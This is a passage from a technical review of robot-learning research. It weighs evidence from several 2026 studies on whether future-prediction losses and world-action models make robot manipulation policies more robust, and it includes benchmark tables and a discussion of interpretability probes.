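| Pixels of video (WanVAE) | 72.4 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 70.4 |
| Objects and boundaries (DINOv3) | 74.1 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
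| Image content tied to language (SigLIP) | 73.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| Three-dimensional geometry (VGGT) | 73.4 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| Motion in video (V-JEPA 2.1) | 72.5 | 72.7 | 77.8 | 70.7 |

With alignment, every target did better than no prediction, and the choice of target made little difference. ImageVAE, whose features preserve enough detail to rebuild the image, came within 0.3 points of DINOv3 overall. It scored higher than DINOv3 under noise (75.4% against 71.8%) but lower on reworded instructions (86.8% against 89.5%).

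The choice of prediction target affected scores more when the action expert had access to the prediction. With video motion features, the future expert had the best score in the table, while the external predictor scored slightly below the plain policy. In both designs, the encoder that produces the target also supplies features of the current frame, so changing it alters the policy's input as well as its target. When Ma and colleagues varied the input encoder and the target separately, the external predictor scored close to the plain policy whenever the target was V-JEPA 2.1, regardless of the input encoder.

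### Starting from a policy that already knows robots

Qwen3-VL-2B had no robot training before these experiments. Ma and colleagues also added the four designs to π0.5, a policy with about 3 billion weights that Physical Intelligence had already trained on a lot of robot data. They tested the resulting policies on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-arm tasks with 50 demonstrations each. They trained the policies in clean scenes, then tested them either in clean scenes or in randomised ones with clutter and changes to the lighting, textures and table height. Success rates are in per cent.

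| Backbone and test scenes | Actions only | Alignment | Future queries | Future expert | External predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, clean | 52.3 | 62.3 | 64.7 | 62.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, randomised | 12.7 | 14.8 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| π0.5, clean | 69.1 | 63.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| π0.5, randomised | 46.4 | 41.0 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 48.5 |

With the Qwen backbone, alignment raised success by 10 percentage points in clean scenes. Success on the longest tasks rose more, from 30.7% to 48.8%. In randomised scenes, alignment added only 2.1 points, and retention stayed at 24%.

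With π0.5, alignment did harm. It cost more than 5 points in both kinds of scene, and the loss persisted over three training runs. Ma and colleagues then varied the loss weight λ:

| λ | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| 0.01 | 67.8 | 45.2 |
| 0.05 | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| 0.10 | 63.6 | 41.0 |
| 0.20 | 60.2 | 37.8 |

π0.5 performed better as the prediction loss was given less weight, and best when the weight was zero. Moving the loss to an earlier layer, or applying it to every layer, reduced performance further. The researchers suggest that the loss distorts visual features that π0.5 learned from robot data. Shelhamer and colleagues warned about this interference in 2016. The future expert and the external predictor, which do most of their predicting in separate layers, each improved π0.5 by 2 to 3 points.

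Ma and colleagues caution that the two backbones also differ in size, vision encoder and action head, so robot pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Still, the table shows that the choice of backbone made more difference than the prediction loss in randomised scenes, where the plain π0.5 succeeded about three times as often as the best Qwen policy across all four designs.

### Few demonstrations, moving objects and real robots

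Yu's proof leaves room for prediction to help when demonstrations are scarce. For alignment, Ma and colleagues found no sign of this:

| Share of demonstrations | LIBERO, actions only → alignment | LIBERO-Plus, actions only → alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.9 → 82.2 | 57.5 → 58.6 |
| 50% | 94.0 → 95.3 | 64.7 → 67.8 |
| 100% | 96.7 → 98.6 | 71.8 → 74.1 |

With a quarter of the data, alignment lowered nominal success, and its gain on LIBERO-Plus was the smallest across the three data sizes. The future expert did better, gaining 4.9, 7.0 and 4.4 points on LIBERO-Plus at the three sizes. With future queries and 25% of the data, average LIBERO success fell to 70.1%, and success in the Goal suite fell from 77.6% to 28.8%. Retraining with two other seeds gave much the same result.

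Prediction should be most useful with moving objects, because the robot has to aim for where an object will be. Ma and colleagues tested this on DOMINO, a simulated benchmark with 35 tasks involving moving objects. The plain policy succeeded 10.6% of the time and the policy with alignment 11.9%, a difference of less than two standard errors over 3,500 episodes. The future expert reached 15.5% and the external predictor 15.1%.

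Trials on a real Franka arm gave a similar ordering. Each policy made 40 attempts at each of four tasks, two with stationary objects and two with a moving one. Alignment raised success from 61.3% to 81.3% with stationary objects and from 28.8% to 36.3% with moving ones, the latter a gain of only six successes in 80 attempts. The future expert reached 82.5% with stationary objects and 65.0% with moving ones. Ma and colleagues didn't disturb the real robot, so these are all nominal success rates.

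Using future prediction only as a training loss, so that it affects the policy only through the backbone's weights, seems to help least where anticipation matters most. But the future expert adds parameters and an extra image stream as well as a prediction for the policy to read, and the DOMINO and real-robot tests have no control that separates their effects.

### Predicting image tokens in VLANeXt

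In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested future prediction as one of many possible additions to a VLA. They trained the policy to predict the image eight steps ahead as a sequence of discrete visual tokens. They tested it on the Spatial suite, where nominal success was 98.0% with and without prediction. The prediction module adds layers between the backbone and the action network, so the result may also reflect those layers.

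The table sets their changes on LIBERO-Plus, in percentage points, beside those for alignment.

| Category | Alignment (Ma and colleagues) | Image tokens (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | +9.8 | +7.2 |
| Robot | −1.7 | +18.1 |
| Language | −1.9 | −9.3 |
| Light | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Background | +0.6 | +5.0 |
| Noise | +6.5 | +1.2 |
| Layout | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| Overall | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The overall gains are almost equal, and in both experiments the policies got better at handling camera changes and worse at handling reworded instructions. The results differ most in the robot category, where an improvement of 18 points, from 62.2% to 80.3%, is far too large to be chance in 350 episodes. At first sight, this is the improvement one would hope to see in a policy that has learned the effects of its own movements.

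But Wu and colleagues got nearly the same improvement without predicting observations. They tried another auxiliary loss, which splits the predicted and expert action sequences into slow and fast components and penalises errors in the slow components more. Robot success rose to 78.6%. Overall success rose to 93.1%, compared with 90.3% with image prediction and 87.7% with neither loss. The action loss barely increased the resources needed for training, whereas image prediction nearly tripled them. Wu and colleagues left image prediction out of their standard recipe.

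The finished VLANeXt policy scored 97.4% across all four LIBERO suites. Adding image-token prediction gave 96.4%, and predicting DINOv3 features of the same future frame gave 97.7%. Predicting the last frame of the episode gave 96.6%. Repeated runs of Ma and colleagues' plain policy ranged from 96.5% to 97.1%, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence of a real effect. These losses probably add almost nothing to a strong policy in undisturbed LIBERO.

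### Video prediction against forward and inverse dynamics

World-action models (WAMs) usually start from a video generator and produce future observations together with actions. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one such architecture on cloning alone and on cloning with other objectives. The added objectives were video generation, forward dynamics and inverse dynamics. Video generation predicts future frames from the current observation and the instruction, and forward dynamics also receives the actions.

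On LIBERO-Plus, cloning alone succeeded 77.96% of the time, and cloning with video generation succeeded 81.22% of the time. Adding forward dynamics helped only marginally, and adding inverse dynamics did slightly worse than cloning alone. This fits the theory poorly, because forward dynamics, which includes the action, resembles the objective in Rakelly and colleagues' guarantee. Including the action didn't raise BYOL-γ's average success either.

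Video generation raised success under camera changes by 13.32 points but did not improve it in the robot and layout categories. This agrees well with the pattern of results for alignment, which came from a different group using a different architecture. Tang and colleagues also found that the gradients from video generation and forward dynamics were nearly orthogonal to the cloning gradient, as Zhang and colleagues found for terminal output, while those from inverse dynamics pointed more in the same direction as the cloning gradient.

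A policy trained on all four objectives from the start scored about 77.2%, less than one trained with cloning alone. The best result, 83.15%, came from using only cloning and video generation for the first 80% of training, then adding the two dynamics objectives for the last 20%.

On RoboCasa-GR1, in which a simulated humanoid does 24 two-handed tabletop tasks, cloning alone beat every combination of objectives. Tang and colleagues conclude that the extra objectives hurt under familiar conditions and that future prediction helps under unfamiliar ones. I would be a little more cautious, because they tested familiar conditions on RoboCasa-GR1 and unfamiliar ones on LIBERO-Plus, so the robot, tasks and demonstrations also differed. Ma and colleagues tested both conditions on LIBERO tasks, and alignment helped in both.

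Tang and colleagues also trained policies on DROID, a collection of real-robot demonstrations, and measured how well they predicted the expert's actions in held-out tasks. Video generation lowered the mean squared error from 0.0769 to 0.0697. However, no robot executed the predicted actions, and de Haan and colleagues' driving examples show that a closer match to held-out actions does not guarantee better performance when a policy is in control.

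### The case for predicting features

Predicting pixels can waste a network's capacity on irrelevant changes, as Nair and colleagues pointed out. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-JEPA* that this is especially harmful when a policy learns from ordinary videos of people. Camera shake, changing light and passers-by can alter the image more than the movement of the object in someone's hand does.

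They also point out a shortcut in some methods that show the network both the current and the future frame and train it to produce a compact "latent action" that explains the change. The network can copy the future frame into the latent action, which makes the prediction easy but gives the policy no information about actions.

VLA-JEPA avoids the shortcut by giving the backbone only the current frame. The backbone produces a few latent tokens, and a separate predictor estimates the features of the next frames from these tokens and the features of the frames so far. A frozen video encoder supplies the target features. The prediction loss applies both to robot recordings, where the policy also learns to output actions, and to human videos, which have no action labels.

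This last property may be the best practical argument for observation prediction, because behaviour cloning can't use video without actions. Sun and colleagues pretrained policies with and without 220,000 short human videos. The videos raised success only from 96.1% to 97.2% on LIBERO, but from 62.9% to 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, with gains of 23 points when the camera changed, 28 with added noise and 11 when the robot's starting pose changed. Retention rose from 65% to 82%. On SimplerEnv, however, which tests policies trained on real recordings in simulation, the videos lowered success with one robot from 78.4% to 65.2% and made no difference with the other.

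Both versions had the prediction loss, so the comparison measures the value of the videos, not of the loss. The main experiments also don't replace the feature target with pixels. Direct comparisons elsewhere are mixed. DINOv3 features beat image tokens by 1.3 points in VLANeXt, but beat ImageVAE by only 0.3 points with alignment.

When a grasp failed on a real robot, Sun and colleagues saw VLA-JEPA try to recover by reopening its gripper and grasping again. They didn't see this in π0 or π0.5. They credit the human videos, in which people often grasp repeatedly, and note that robot demonstrations rarely include a second attempt. They don't report how often VLA-JEPA retried or how often retrying worked.

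### Training signal or run-time input

Prediction might help a policy because the loss improves its features, or because the policy uses the predicted future to choose an action. The difference matters for deployment because generating video at every step is slow. *Fast-WAM* (2026) examined this question using two ways of connecting video and actions. The joint connection gives the action tokens access to the future-video tokens. The fast connection removes that access, so the policy can act without generating future video.

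Wu and colleagues ran this test within VLANeXt, using the video generator WAN2.2-5B as the backbone. Success on LIBERO was 95.6% with no video loss, 98.2% with the fast connection and 97.6% with the joint one. The policy therefore got almost all the benefit without reading the predicted future. However, the better connection varied by suite. The joint connection led the fast one by 98.2% to 96.0% on Long but trailed it by about 2.6 points on Spatial and Goal.

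A student project at Stanford separated the two mechanisms on the same video generator and got the opposite result. Success on LIBERO was 0% for the plain policy, 1.7% with a video loss alone and 27.5% when the policy could also read the video. This result deserves little weight because the student's policies were far from fully trained. Wu and colleagues' plain policy completed more than 95% of the same kinds of task with that generator. Reading a forecast may help a policy start learning, but this result doesn't show that it makes a competent policy more robust.

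Reading the generated future at run time looks more important under perturbation. Tang and colleagues compared two pairs of designs that differ in whether the action tokens can read the generated future. The designs that could read it led by 16.1 and 14.9 points on LIBERO-Plus but trailed by 2.3 and 4.0 points on RoboCasa-GR1. The LIBERO-Plus gaps are several times larger than any gain from alignment, and they suggest that testing on undisturbed LIBERO can miss most of the effect of reading the future.

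Tang and colleagues then altered the predictions while the trained policies were acting. Mixing noise into the predicted frames changed the actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. Swapping the order of the two predicted time slots changed the actions by 13% to 14% on LIBERO-Plus and cut success by 24 to 32 points.

The policies clearly respond to the predicted future, but swapping its order hurt their performance more than adding noise did, which is odd if a robot uses the forecast to see where the cup will be. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on the forecast's temporal order and not on its exact content. However, the noise left at least half of the original signal in place, so a rough forecast may have been enough. The swap also gave the policy an order it had probably never seen in training, and a network can fail on such an input even if it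 doesn't use the order to anticipate anything. Replacing the forecast with a correctly ordered one from a different episode would test more directly whether the policy uses the forecast's content.

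## Comparing finished robot models and their internal features

Many claims about the robustness of world-action models (WAMs) come from comparing finished models that different groups built with their own data and training recipes. These comparisons show how complete systems perform under perturbations, but they can't isolate the effect of the prediction loss.

### WAMs and VLAs under the same perturbations

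In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models on LIBERO-Plus and on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark they made by applying the same seven kinds of change to RoboTwin's two-armed tasks. Three of the models are WAMs: Cosmos-Policy and GE-Act, with about 2 billion weights each, and LingBot-VA, with about 5 billion. π0.5 and X-VLA are VLAs that don't predict future images.

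The table shows percentage success rates on LIBERO-Plus. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT and Fast-WAM are reference scores that Ma and colleagues list beside their own controlled comparison. OpenVLA-OFT predicts only actions. VLA-JEPA and Fast-WAM train with a future-prediction loss but don't generate the future when they act.

| | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA | VLA-JEPA | Fast-WAM | GE-Act | Cosmos-Policy |
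|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, undisturbed | 96.9 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 94.4 | 98.5 |
| LIBERO-Plus, overall | 85.7 | 69.6 | 71.4 | 77.9 | 49.1 | 80.3 | 82.2 |
| Camera | 75.4 | 56.4 | 23.4 | 64.2 | 18.8 | 60.7 | 75.8 |
| Robot | 77.5 | 31.9 | 89.7 | 67.7 | 45.7 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| Language | 85.6 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 77.4 | 81.7 |
| Light | 96.9 | 88.7 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
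| Background | 94.6 | 93.3 | 96.0 | 93.4 | 45.7 | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| Noise | 89.7 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 65.8 | 29.8 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| Layout | 85.7 | 74.2 | 71.8 | 83.9 | 62.7 | 80.2 | 82.2 |

Success on undisturbed tasks varies by only 4 points, but success under perturbation ranges from 49.1% to 85.7%. π0.5, which doesn't predict images, does best under perturbation. Fast-WAM does worst, trailing OpenVLA-OFT by 20 points despite doing slightly better on undisturbed tasks. Cosmos-Policy comes second overall, and its only clear lead over π0.5 is 3 points under noise.

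WAMs did better on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. MOTUS, a hybrid, contains a video generator but produces its actions through a separate vision-language model.

| | π0.5 | X-VLA | MOTUS | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, undisturbed | 78.4 | 65.6 | 87.0 | 92.1 |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, overall | 58.6 | 53.1 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Camera | 45.6 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 28.9 |
| Robot | 27.6 | 65.2 | 85.0 | 36.2 |
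| Language | 74.4 | 64.4 | 83.2 | 87.3 |
| Light | 49.6 | 63.1 | 84.6 | 89.0 |
| Background | 71.7 | 58.6 | 84.4 | 91.3 |
| Noise | 64.9 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 80.9 |
| Layout | 56.8 | 34.8 | 82.8 | 87.9 |

LingBot-VA leads in five of the seven categories but performs poorly with a moved camera or an unfamiliar starting pose. Much of its overall lead comes from its higher nominal success rate. It retains 81% of that success, the same as X-VLA, while MOTUS retains 82% and π0.5 retains 75%.

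Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from video helps little when the geometry of the scene changes. In the controlled experiments, however, future prediction helped most consistently under camera changes. Both findings can be true, because a prediction loss can raise a policy's success rate under camera changes and still leave it low.

They attribute the WAMs' strengths to what a video generator has already learned from web video about how scenes change. Policy training then mainly has to teach it which action leads from the present to the predicted future. Vision-language models learn mostly from still images and text, so a VLA needs more varied robot data to compensate, which π0.5 had. Cosmos-Policy fits this explanation well because it had no general robot training before it was fine-tuned on the tasks. LingBot-VA fits less well because it had 16,000 hours of data from many kinds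 of robot.

The researchers also inspected the images that Cosmos-Policy predicts. These stayed accurate when the lighting changed or the input was noisy, and they showed the moving arm without the noise. Some unfamiliar backgrounds severely distorted the predicted images, and the researchers expect such distortions to lead to inaccurate actions. They may not, because Tang and colleagues found that their policies' actions barely changed when they mixed noise into the forecast.

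Predicting the future at run time also takes longer. π0.5 took 63 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, and Cosmos-Policy took 390 milliseconds. LingBot-VA took 480 milliseconds with its real-robot settings and 5.2 seconds with its RoboTwin settings.

### Differences unrelated to prediction

Kadam and Parsa (2026) point out in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* that new robot architectures usually come with different data, backbones and training schedules. This makes it hard to tell what caused a gain. For instance, Cosmos-Policy and π0.5 differ in whether they predict images, but also in what data their backbones were trained on, how much robot data was used and how they produce actions.

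Such differences can change a model's score considerably. The published LIBERO-Plus score for π0 is 53.6%, but Zhang and colleagues got 69.4% when they reran the model with a different software implementation. Success under camera changes was 61.0% instead of 13.8%, although nominal success was 3 points lower. The 16-point gap in overall score is about seven times the gain from alignment in Ma and colleagues' controlled test, even though neither version of π0 predicts future images.

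The fine-tuning recipe can have an even larger effect. OpenVLA-OFT starts from the same pretrained model as OpenVLA but outputs chunks of continuous actions in parallel, among other changes. *Robust-WAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists LIBERO-Plus scores of 15.6% for OpenVLA and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues' results showed that more varied training scenes can also help a great deal.

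Cosmos-Policy's high score and Fast-WAM's low score therefore aren't evidence for or against the prediction loss. Testing the loss requires comparing policies that differ only in whether they were trained with it.

### Appearance and the choice of prediction target

Fast-WAM may be fragile because it predicts details of appearance, such as texture and lighting. Video generators usually work on frames compressed by a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to encode an image in fewer numbers and then rebuild its pixels, so the numbers have to preserve these details. Yan and colleagues argue that this makes the action network sensitive to appearance too, so a change in lighting can disturb the robot's actions even when the task is the same.

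Their method, Robust-WAM, keeps the video generator and adds a second prediction target. It places learned query tokens in front of the action tokens, one for each combination of future frame and camera, so eight frames and two cameras give 16 queries. Each query receives the position code of the action step that leads to its frame. A linear layer transforms the action network's output for each query, and the added loss measures the cosine distance between the result and DINOv3's summary of the real future frame, averaged over the queries. Ma and colleagues used the same distance. After training, Robust-WAM discards the linear layer and DINOv3 but keeps the queries, so the action network can still read them.

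Yan and colleagues trained each of two WAMs with and without this addition, using the same data and schedule for both versions. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| | Fast-WAM | GE-Act |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, undisturbed | 97.6 → 97.9 | 96.5 → 97.3 |
| LIBERO-Plus, overall | 49.7 → 58.9 | 78.0 → 80.9 |
| Camera | 16.3 → 28.7 | 51.9 → 54.8 |
| Robot | 44.4 → 43.4 | 77.9 → 82.3 |
| Language | 68.1 → 73.6 | 79.4 → 82.9 |
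| Light | 78.9 → 90.2 | 95.4 → 95.2 |
| Background | 52.3 → 62.6 | 84.7 → 87.1 |
| Noise | 37.9 → 56.8 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| Layout | 60.5 → 67.8 | 82.8 → 85.4 |

Retention rose from 51% to 60% for Fast-WAM and from 81% to 83% for GE-Act. Fast-WAM gained most under noise, camera, lighting and background changes, as expected if appearance was the problem. Both versions of each model already predicted video, so the comparison measures the value of a better prediction target, not the value of predicting the future.

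In one control, the queries had to match the current frame instead of future ones. Fast-WAM then scored 52.7%, so about a third of the 9.2-point gain didn't require predicting the future. The control may understate that share because, with only the current frame from each of two cameras, the 16 queries had just two different targets, which gives the network less to learn from.

Yan and colleagues also tested GE-Act on a real arm, training it under white light and then switching to purple or cyan. The success rate fell from 80.0% to 57.3% without the addition and from 82.7% to 80.0% with it. Each version made 150 attempts under coloured light, and the 23-point gap between them there is more than four standard errors.

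It's less clear that pixel reconstruction is the cause. GE-Act also works in a VAE's latent space, and it scores about 80% on LIBERO-Plus. LDA-1B, a WAM that predicts DINO features instead, scores 45.5%, and its retention of 50% is no better than Fast-WAM's. Yan and colleagues attribute this to LDA-1B's lack of video pretraining, but the models in this comparison, too, differ in many ways.

Tang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a controlled comparison of eight encoders. On LIBERO-Plus, encoders that process each frame separately did better than those that combine several frames, especially under noise and camera changes. The separate-frame group included a VAE that reconstructs pixels. On undisturbed RoboCasa-GR1 tasks, the ranking reversed. When they replaced recent frames with earlier ones from the same episode, performance dropped much more for policies with multi-frame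 encoders.

Ma and colleagues' results are consistent with this: their single-image VAE beat their video VAE in all four designs. Fast-WAM's problem may therefore come partly from how its latent space combines frames, though GE-Act's higher score suggests that the rest of the training matters too.

### Features that anticipate the future

Success rates can't show whether a policy represents what will happen next. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) looked for such representations in seven finished policies using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. This often yields features that researchers can interpret, such as one that is active while the gripper closes.

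Mai and colleagues sorted the features into three types. Memorised features are active in only a few episodes, reactive features follow the current scene or phase of the task, and predictive features carry information about later states or actions. They used seven statistics for sorting, one of which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the model's later internal states. They labelled about 45 features per model by hand and trained a simple classifier to label the rest.

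The table shows the share of predictive features in two parts of each model. It also shows how far the robot moved objects it should have left alone, as an average path length in the LIBERO simulator.

| Policy | Predictive, current-scene features (%) | Predictive, future-stream features (%) | Distractor path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 17.0 | 53.2 | 0.174 |
| VLA-JEPA | 13.2 | 16.9 | 0.036 |
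| Fast-WAM | 4.0 | 7.3 | 0.673 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 2.7 | 5.9 | 0.017 |
| π0.5 | 1.2 | none | 0.687 |
| π0 | 0.8 | none | 0.814 |
| X-VLA | 0.3 | none | 0.736 |

The four policies with future prediction had more predictive features than the three VLAs, and three of the four disturbed distractors much less. But the two measures were only loosely related. Cosmos-Policy disturbed distractors least despite having few predictive features, while Fast-WAM had slightly more and disturbed distractors almost as much as the VLAs did. Also, LingBot-VA's path length comes from the Long suite alone, whereas the other policies attempted all four suites.

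On RoboTwin 2.0, the result for distractors partly reversed. The distractors' average path was 0.106 for LingBot-VA, 0.010 for π0.5 and 0.004 for Fast-WAM. However, π0.5 failed while hardly moving in 53% of its episodes, compared with 6% for LingBot-VA, so its lower figure doesn't show that it avoids distractors better. Distractor movement is hard to interpret unless the policies succeed about equally often, because a robot that stands still doesn't disturb any objects.

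The feature labels are uncertain too. On held-out examples, the LIBERO classifier matched the hand labels about 90% of the time. However, only 18 of the hand-labelled features were clearly predictive, and none of those came from the three VLAs. Those VLAs also have no separate stream for the future, so the fairest comparison is between the current-scene features, where Fast-WAM and π0.5 differ by less than 3 percentage points.

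Mai and colleagues tested whether the features' match with later states could be due to chance. In Fast-WAM's future stream, the match weakened when they used random directions or shuffled the later states, but hardly changed when they reversed time. The features may therefore reflect what an episode looks like in general as much as what comes next.

Mai and colleagues also tried to predict whether an episode would succeed from summaries of its features. Leaving out the predictive features made these forecasts worse in the action and future streams but slightly better in the current-scene stream. They call their evidence "associative rather than causal". A feature can be active before every successful grasp without influencing the grasp.

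### Testing whether a policy uses its predictions

To show that a feature affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and watch what the robot does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) shows that such edits can change a policy's behaviour while it runs, without further training. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) counts a feature as a mechanism only if injecting it into the network produces the expected change in a rollout. However, a feature can pass either test without representing a consequence.

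Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a probe for consequences. They ask whether a simple calculation on the policy's features can give the result of a candidate action:

ψ(F_u(x)) ≈ ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩

Here x is the physical state, u is a sequence of actions, F_u(x) is the state those actions lead to, and ψ is a quantity of interest, such as the gripper's height. λ(x) are the policy's features, and γ(u) is a set of weights that depends on the actions. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

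Suppose the gripper is 10 cm above the table and the policy's features are (10, 1), the current height and a constant. A linear probe can correctly predict the height after each action, using weights (1, 4) to get 14 cm when the gripper rises by 4 cm and weights (1, −4) to get 6 cm when it drops by 4 cm. But the features contain only the current height, and the effect of the action comes from the probe's weights. An accurate probe therefore doesn't prove that the policy anticipates anything. A better test would be to predict whether a cup will tip over, and to compare the result with that of a second probe on an ordinary image encoder.

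Jeong and colleagues prove that features suitable for such a probe exist for a broad class of physical systems, but they do not prove that training produces them. They also define steering as shifting the features in a direction that raises or lowers the expected outcome of the policy's own actions. In OpenVLA-OFT, linear probing and steering were competitive with more flexible nonlinear methods. OpenVLA-OFT has no future-prediction loss, so a policy may provide enough information for probing and steering without one.

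Conversely, a policy can predict the future without predicting what its own actions will do. *ChangeWAM* (2026) gave the same model two action sequences from each starting point, the recorded one and one with the arm's movements halved. The two predicted videos were identical in all 160 comparisons when the connection from actions to video was switched off, and always differed when it was on. This shows that the connection makes the forecast depend on the actions, but not that the forecast predicts their effects correctly.

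Tang and colleagues came closest to a causal test by swapping the order of the predicted frames. Success fell by 6 to 11 points on undisturbed RoboCasa-GR1 tasks and by much more on LIBERO-Plus. This method works only for policies that read a generated future, so it can't test those whose designers discard the prediction head.

No published study seems to have compared the internal features of cloned policies trained with and without a consequence-prediction loss. Such a study would need several training runs of each kind, with the same data and backbone. Researchers would first look for features that predict the results of different actions from the same state, including bad actions that the expert never took. They would then edit, for example, the features that indicate a cup is about to tip, without changing those for its current position, and check whether the robot changes its grip.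 They would also make a random edit of the same size to measure how much any disturbance to the network affects the grip.

The last step would be to remove those features while perturbing the robot's actions. If the policy trained with the loss recovers more often than the one trained without it, and removing the features eliminates that advantage, the policy is probably using its predictions to recover. If the advantage remains, something else must explain it, such as better vision.
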